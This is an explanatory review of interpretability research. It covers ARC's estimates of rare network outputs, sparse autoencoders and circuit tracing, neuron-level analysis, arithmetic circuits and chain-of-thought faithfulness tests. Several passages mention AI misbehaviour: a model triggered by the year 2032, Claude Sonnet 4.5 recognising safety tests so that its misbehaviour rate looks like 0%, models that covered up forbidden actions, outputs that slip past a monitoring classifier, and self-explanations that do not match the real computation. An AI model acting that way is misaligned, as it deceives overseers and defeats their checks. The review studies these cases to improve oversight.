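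ARC's goal is a "matching sampling principle", under which every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation is that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

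These explanations are meant for algorithms to use, and people may find them as incomprehensible as the network itself. An explanation as long as the weights also fails the test of compression. ARC accepts both limitations because it wants reliable estimates and doubts that people could ever understand everything relevant to safety inside a large network.

### Estimates carried through the layers

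Analyzing the hidden unit above required only the variances and covariance of its inputs. To handle a whole network, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass a summary of the activations from layer to layer. They use this to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The networks are plain stacks of layers with random weights, like those at the start of training.

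The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skew and three-way relationships. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of third order and higher are zero. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs. At each layer, it uses simple algebra to compute the cumulants of the weighted sums, then a series expansion to approximate the cumulants after the layer applies max(0, z). It repeats these steps up to the output and reports the final mean, without running the network on any input.

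Higher orders improve the estimate but require more computation. A layer with 256 units has 256 means, 65,536 variances and covariances, and nearly 17 million third-order cumulants (fewer after removing duplicates). The estimate should therefore be compared with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough target error ε, their best version takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include max(0, z), but the researchers expect it to extend to others.

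At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Sampling often runs faster in practice because nobody has optimised the new code.

The results for rare outputs matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network output 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output equal to the small probability of exceeding 3. Sampling with 5,695 runs will usually produce no examples of an event much rarer than one in 5,695, so it is useless for estimating such probabilities. With similar compute, the new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000.

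Estimates for language models are less advanced. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers. It gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, which no amount of ordinary sampling would reveal. In the paper on these experiments, Gabriel Wu and Hilton found that extrapolating from the activations beat plain sampling, but searching for inputs that produce the rare output did better still. That search still works by running the model on inputs, so extrapolation, the more mechanistic method, came second on real transformers.

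ARC has extended its estimates to other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that compete with sampling on three of them, including estimating the share of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. In June, ARC opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which its own method had struggled (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

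### From random networks to trained ones

None of this yet works for a fully trained network. With random weights, the activations are close to normally distributed, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from normal. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that ignores them will give wrong estimates. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the new result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, so that it includes the cumulants that matter.

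By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. Other evidence suggests that the general problem is hard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest on which its researchers spent substantial effort has 432, and they failed to understand it to the same degree. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of the team concedes that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice for an estimator.

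If that problem were solved, developers could train models directly on the estimates, which would cover dangerous events that never occur in the training samples. Wu and colleagues tried training on estimates on a small scale, teaching a narrow network to imitate a wider random one. It worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's programme assumes that when a network does something surprising, there is a reason for it that an estimator can use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

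Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output. Let C be such a circuit, taking 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that C never turns an input whose last n bits are all zero into an output whose last n bits are all zero. The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

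- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

Counting shows why P is so surprising. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all the possible strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. So about 2ⁿ of them should do so, and the chance that none does is

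(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of these should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For n = 20, the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. ARC suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. There are only about 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits for n = 20, so we should not expect even one of them to have the property by luck.

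Yet some circuits do have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a short piece of advice can describe.

The advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. For each setting of the first n bits, the expected number of outputs ending in n zeros is about one. Since the scrambling is the same for every setting, the chance that no setting gives such an output is about 1/e, or 37%. Given the advice that the first n bits are unchanged, V can accept this circuit even if P is false, because it would no longer be a striking coincidence for P to be true.

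Without this tolerance, the second condition would cover all circuits that lack the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to the much stronger claim that NP = coNP. Roughly, this claim means that whenever a circuit never does a certain thing, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check quickly. Most theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so the exact figure of 99% may not matter much.

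### Is it true?

The conjecture still appears to be open. Refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, because if the two were equal, V could check a full proof and the conjecture would hold. It would follow that P ≠ NP, which would resolve the most famous open problem in computer science. ARC thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

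The other evidence is thin. In the LessWrong discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its proponents report that a similar principle holds for counting triangles in random networks of points and lines, though for a fairly uninteresting reason. They also generated small reversible circuits with property P and found an obvious reason for the property in each case. But small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, and the proponents acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

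One critic in that discussion argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked it and it's true". For example, a simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no reason. The proponents replied that they want explanations only for coincidences that happen more often than expected by chance. Ten bits can describe about a thousand statements, so about ten of them should have a property that occurs 1% of the time, and nobody needs to explain those ten. This answers the example of the program, but it doesn't show that an explanation always exists when chance can't account for a coincidence.

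Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, brought the question closer to AI by replacing the circuits with random neural networks. They showed that a very wide network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if its activation function is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed numbers. The usual function, max(0, z), doesn't average zero, but subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes this. The surprising property is that no input in a large set makes every output negative. With 20 outputs, each negative half the time, all 20 are negative by chance for about one input in a million, so a set of 20 million inputs should contain about 20 such cases.

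Dunbar and Aaronson think the conjecture, if true with an accurate V, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them in AI models. ARC has said it might change direction and give up its belief that networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture is refuted.

The conjecture, if true, would establish only that the advice exists, and finding it could still be hopelessly slow. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism in this way, studying the finished network would not reveal it. ARC therefore wants to build up the explanation during training, as the structure forms.

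### What AI-written proofs change

The need for human labour has limited this research, as has the difficulty of the mathematics. Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies by hand for one toy task, and AI systems can now do much of that kind of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, but AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs about software.

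This makes it much more plausible that AI could find compact proofs for networks larger than the ones that choose the biggest of four numbers. A computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. But AI can't find a short proof if none exists, and Gross and colleagues suspect this is the case for many of the small errors inside networks. Proofs about software can also follow the way programmers divide it into parts with stated purposes, but trained networks have no such plan.

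Deciding what to prove is harder. A proof about software might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. "Crash" and "memory error" have exact definitions, as does "the largest of four numbers", but nobody has an exact definition of an honest answer or a harmless piece of advice. Developers could train a second network to recognise bad outputs and prove that the first rarely produces outputs that the second flags. That proof would be only as reliable as the second network's classifications, and a capable model might learn to produce bad outputs that the second network misses.

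The theorem would also need a precise description of the inputs, and nobody can write one for everything people might ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center proposes to learn about the inputs from samples, on the grounds that the world, unlike the network, hasn't been optimised to look good when tested. It has spent very little time on this part of the problem. Neither difficulty arises for tasks with exact rules, such as board games or formal mathematics, so proofs about trained networks are most likely to succeed there first.

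## What has been found inside large language models

Compact proofs and structural estimates don't yet scale to large language models, so researchers who study these models usually aim for a partial account. They pick one behaviour, look for the features and circuits behind it, and intervene on them to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Neurons are the obvious place to start because a network has a fixed list of them and anyone can read their activations. But researchers kept finding "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image recogniser, was active for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked worse in two 2023 attempts to measure the problem, which Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic had neurons in a small language model rated on a scale from 0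 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

One possible reason is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Suppose a network has two activations and three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero. This gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two features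 are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and both features read as 0.5 instead of 1.

Packing features like this works well as long as they seldom occur together, and most features of text are rare. Small networks trained on artificial data with rare features learn such arrangements. Larger networks have much more room, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations typically overlap by only about 0.016, where 1 means they are identical. But when features are packed this way, a single activation has no readable meaning. In the example, the first activation is 1 for one feature and −0.5 for either of the others.

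*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network with fewer features than neurons could still store those features in directions that don't line up with the neurons, like the sum and difference of the two units in the XOR network.

### Splitting activations into features

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from h:

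h = max(0, W(x − b))
x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here W and b are weights that training adjusts. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, each d is a candidate feature direction, and h records which features are active and how strongly. In the simplest version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …),

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity.

Without the penalty, the answer would be ambiguous. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the activations x = (1, 0) equal both the first direction alone and twice the first direction plus the second and the third. The total activity is 1 for the description with a single feature and 4 for the one with three, so the penalty selects the single feature.

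But the penalty favours short descriptions even when the network uses a longer one. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with one feature for that word and another for words that begin with s. An autoencoder can lower its penalty by including the information about the letter in its direction for "short", which researchers call absorption. Its feature for words that begin with s is then inactive on "short", and anyone who relies on that feature's label will be misled.

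### From features to circuits

Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for finding how one feature leads to another, which a list of features doesn't show. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates a computation instead of reconstructing its input. The transcoder reads the residual stream before each block of neurons and predicts what that block and the later ones will add to the stream. Substituting it for the blocks of neurons gives a "replacement model" made of features that people may be able to interpret.

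The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction that makes its output match the original model's. They also fix the attention pattern at its original values. Apart from the threshold at which each feature becomes active, features now affect one another only through multiplication and addition. If a feature receives an input of 6, the researchers can therefore work out that, say, 4 came from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from the correction. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph and remove the ones that hardly affect the output.

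*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two-step reasoning with simple association.

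Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When those features were suppressed, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance, although it produces only one token at a time.

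Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models. On Neuronpedia, a site for sharing such research, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list a public library that works with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

### How much the methods miss

The features leave out much of what the model computes. OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and substituted its reconstructions for the real activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists such errors among the method's main unsolved problems. The replacement models have the same weakness. The largest one in *Circuit Tracing*, built for an 18-layer model, gave the same most probable next token as the original on only half of the prompts.

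The correction hides this gap in any single graph but doesn't explain it. Fixing the attention pattern also means that the graph can't show why an attention head carried information from one word and not from another. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successful ones. According to Anthropic, understanding a circuit took a few hours of work even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

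A graph can also reproduce the model's output but misrepresent how the model produced it. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to every later layer, so the transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts. Transcoders did this in a toy network that computed a known logical function, and the usual penalties on activity encouraged it. This is a problem for the Dallas example, where researchers want to know whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The swap with California is much better evidence than the graph, because the researchers made the swap in the original model.

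### The negative results of 2025

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would become a general tool, and in 2025 several groups compared them with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was mostly false and that autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, though they were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites further studies in which methods trained on labelled examples did better than sparse autoencoders.

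*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews more worrying evidence that autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests that some gave positive results by chance.

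Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Researchers can do a simple version of this by running the same method on an untrained copy of the network. If the method finds equally convincing features there, those features provide little evidence about what training produced. A swap that turns "Austin" into "Sacramento" would be hard to reproduce in an untrained network, because it hasn't learned any facts about capitals.

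### A return to neurons

Some researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly. Arora and colleagues tested both approaches on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and they measured the gap between the two scores. They then kept a small set of units working and held the rest at their average activations. The faithfulness of the set is

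(gap with only the set working − gap with nothing working) / (normal gap − gap with nothing working).

Suppose the normal gap is 5, the gap with every unit held at its average is 1, and the gap with only the chosen set working is 4.6. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. Arora and colleagues also ran the opposite test, holding only the chosen units at their averages, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

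About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, although the model has some 459,000. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier studies had favoured autoencoders partly because those studies looked at the outputs of a block of neurons, after the block's final weights had mixed the neurons' activations together. Using the activations themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

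A plausible reason for the difference is that the non-linear function in the block acts on each neuron separately, so the computation depends on which neuron holds which number. The outputs have no such special arrangement, because rotating them, and the later weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, since they are parts of the original model.

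In October 2026, Cammarata made the much broader claim that he and other researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image recogniser InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. He thinks the last layer was unreadable mainly because of the network's design. When he added improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

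Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions separately. Roughly 90% of these directions have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. Cammarata thinks that much of what looks like a mixture comes from neurons extending their jobs during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

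The following month, his company, Goodfire, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also tested the descriptions by switching a neuron off and supplying activations that a model had guessed from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

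Goodfire's business is interpretability, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. But researchers elsewhere have reached compatible conclusions, including Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had invested heavily in autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raised the probability of "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

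Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

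### What a label leaves out

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

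| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons are enough for subject–verb agreement, because choosing between "is" and "are" is a much narrower task than giving the right probability to every possible next token. Even a perfect label for each neuron would not make a model easy to understand, since a full explanation of one token from the largest Gemma 3 would involve 286,000 labels and the connections between them.

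A label also describes only when a neuron is active, not what the network computes. Engineers know exactly what makes each transistor in the MOS 6502 chip switch, but that alone doesn't explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several senses in which a unit can have a single meaning. It might be active on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play one causal role, and the same unit can meet one standard and fail another. When researchers tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

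Tigges and colleagues anticipated some of this. They group a neuron's activations by the other neurons it interacts with, and classify the neuron by its role in those circuits as well as by the text that activates it. Their tests of descriptions are also much more demanding than those on GPT-2 XL. But a neuron's role is still only one small step in an algorithm, and neither the essay nor its companion paper recovers a complete algorithm for any large model's behaviour.

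Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results came from. The critic argues that a good explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations and be more informative than reading the prompt. Suggested tests include gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model must learn from its input. Geiger and colleagues also require a proposed algorithm to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. This standard matters most for safety, where the dangerous cases are usually ones that nobody has tried.

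### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good case for studying what kind of reasoning these parts produce together, because people can compare the model's method with the standard one. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The model uses parallel paths instead of adding the digits from the right and carrying. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives about 92. Another finds the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

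When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. This description justifies the answer but doesn't match the circuit that produced it. The carrying rule that researchers once proposed for Llama 3.1 8B also turned out to play little part in that model's answers.

The features for last digits were also active in text other than ordinary sums. One passage listed articles in a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, and the model had to predict the year of volume 36. That year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the features for "ends in 9" plus "ends in 6" helped to predict it. A table of memorised sums wouldn't apply to a list of citations, so this is evidence that the model has learned a general step and uses it in different contexts.

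Nikankin and colleagues (2024) gave a quite different account of addition in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four open models and found a small set of neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb. One neuron might be active when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it is even or has a particular remainder. Each neuron raises the probability of all the answers that fit its rule. For 36 + 59, both 93 and 95 fit "between 90 and 100" and "odd", but only 95 fits "ends in 5". Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a sum reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

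Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines positions on several circles with a component that grows with the number. Positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. The models add two numbers by adding their angles, much as the networks trained on modular addition do.

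| Numbers per full turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Possible answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to a language model's activations for numbers. One component of the helix grows with the number, so it can separate 95 from 195. Overwriting the activations with the fitted helix preserved much of their effect on the model's answers. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't work out exactly how the neurons turn the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum.

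"Bag of heuristics" and "trigonometry" may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, as "clock", "pizza" and their common description do for modular addition. A neuron that follows the circle with ten numbers per turn is most active for one last digit, so a researcher who looked only at that neuron would call it a heuristic about last digits. The circle with 100 numbers per turn gives a rough idea of size, like the estimating path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described the activity of many individual neurons with the same waves. Nobody has shown that both descriptions fit the same computation in Claude, whose weights are not public.

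Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined, but the account can be used to predict mistakes. If a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should usually produce an answer that is wrong by a multiple of ten. The search rule of a chess program allows the same kind of prediction. The account is narrow, however, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers below 100. Models split long numbers into several tokens, so adding those must involve further steps that these circuits don't cover.

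### Fractured representations and sparse transformers

A network can also give the right outputs even when its internal representations are badly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw almost exactly the same picture by computing a colour for each point. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked and the software made small changes to the networks behind them. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished image.

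Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull could open or close the mouth and leave the rest intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because changing one feature changes others too.

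They suggest that large models may have the same fault, but their experiment doesn't show it. Each network had only one picture to learn, so training never rewarded a structure that would also work elsewhere. The last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are used for both sums and citations, are evidence against the suggestion. Labels for individual neurons would not settle whether large models have the fault. If a model counts apples with one set of neurons and people with another, every neuron could have a single clear job while the model has no general ability to count.

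OpenAI researchers have trained networks to be easier to understand, rather than searching for order in ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need.

One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Near the start of the model, one neuron in the circuit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes double from single. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines which mark comes next. A programmer could write this down as a rule and use it to predict where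 the model will fail. The circuit is much closer to a complete algorithm than anything found in a large commercial model.

Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest language models are far bigger than that. Sparse models can do some language tasks with short mechanisms, though an ordinary transformer may do the same tasks differently.

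### Complete understanding or useful understanding

Slow progress has changed the goals of some leading teams. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, who worked out the circular algorithm for modular addition, announced that it would no longer aim for near-complete reverse engineering. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress with "proxy tasks", which give objective feedback on something close to the real goal.

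One reason was the team's experience in 2024, when it spent months reducing the error in autoencoders' reconstructions of activations. A smaller error was clearly better, but nobody knew how small it had to be or how much a given improvement mattered. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it compared autoencoders with other methods on practical tasks.

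*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of how researchers can discover that a test result is misleading without fully understanding the model. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests, which made the score hard to trust. Researchers found a direction in its activations connected with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

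Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can't rely on reading it to catch bad behaviour. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why.

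Neither team claims the older aim is impossible. DeepMind's researchers say they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and that others should continue to pursue it. Their argument is about priorities, and it is strongest if very capable systems arrive soon, since an account that takes decades would come too late to help.

In the discussion of the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact and by whether it is likely to pay off within ten years. He argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another participant answered that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that people can reduce the risk a great deal without first understanding intelligence. Dewey and Soares had disagreed about much the same thing in 2017, in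 relation to theories of ideal reasoners.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that complete understanding is still worth pursuing. He compared partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with a mistaken picture for a long time. He compared complete understanding to using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also hoped that a deeper understanding would carry over to future systems that work differently from today's. Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If neurons are already readable, researchers can experiment on the network itself, with AI agents doing most of the work, without first solving how to decompose it.

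The agents remove part of the old obstacle, since people no longer have to spend hours on every circuit. But they can't by themselves tell a correct explanation from one that merely fits, and many explanations often fit the same network. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a small example of why this still matters. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests, so 8% may not be the true rate either. Finding out would take a fuller account of how the model recognises a test.

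## The explanation a model gives of itself

A language model can describe its own reasoning in seconds, while researchers can spend hours tracing one circuit. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and any model can explain an answer after giving it. The model reads its chain of thought while producing the answer, so the text can affect the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't, though it may still be accurate if the model has some access to what it did. It may also just repeat the textbook method, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to carry the 1 in an addition.

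### Changing the text to see what happens

Suppose a model is asked for 23 × 17 + 58 and writes "23 × 17 is 391, and 391 + 58 is 449". *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises four tests, devised by Lanham and colleagues (2023), of whether an answer depends on such text. Researchers can ask for the answer before the model has finished its reasoning. If it still answers 449, the missing text was unnecessary. They can insert a mistake, such as 381 in place of 391, and a model that relies on the text should then answer 439. They can reword the text without changing its meaning, which shouldn't change the answer. Or they can replace the text with meaningless filler, and if the model still answers 449, the answer didn't depend on the words.

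These tests are interventions, like the ones on activations, except that anybody can read the text being changed. They can mislead in both directions. A model that corrects the false 381 will answer 449, so its answer will seem not to depend on text that it used. An answer can also depend on every word of a chain of thought that leaves out the most important influence, and the test won't reveal the omission.

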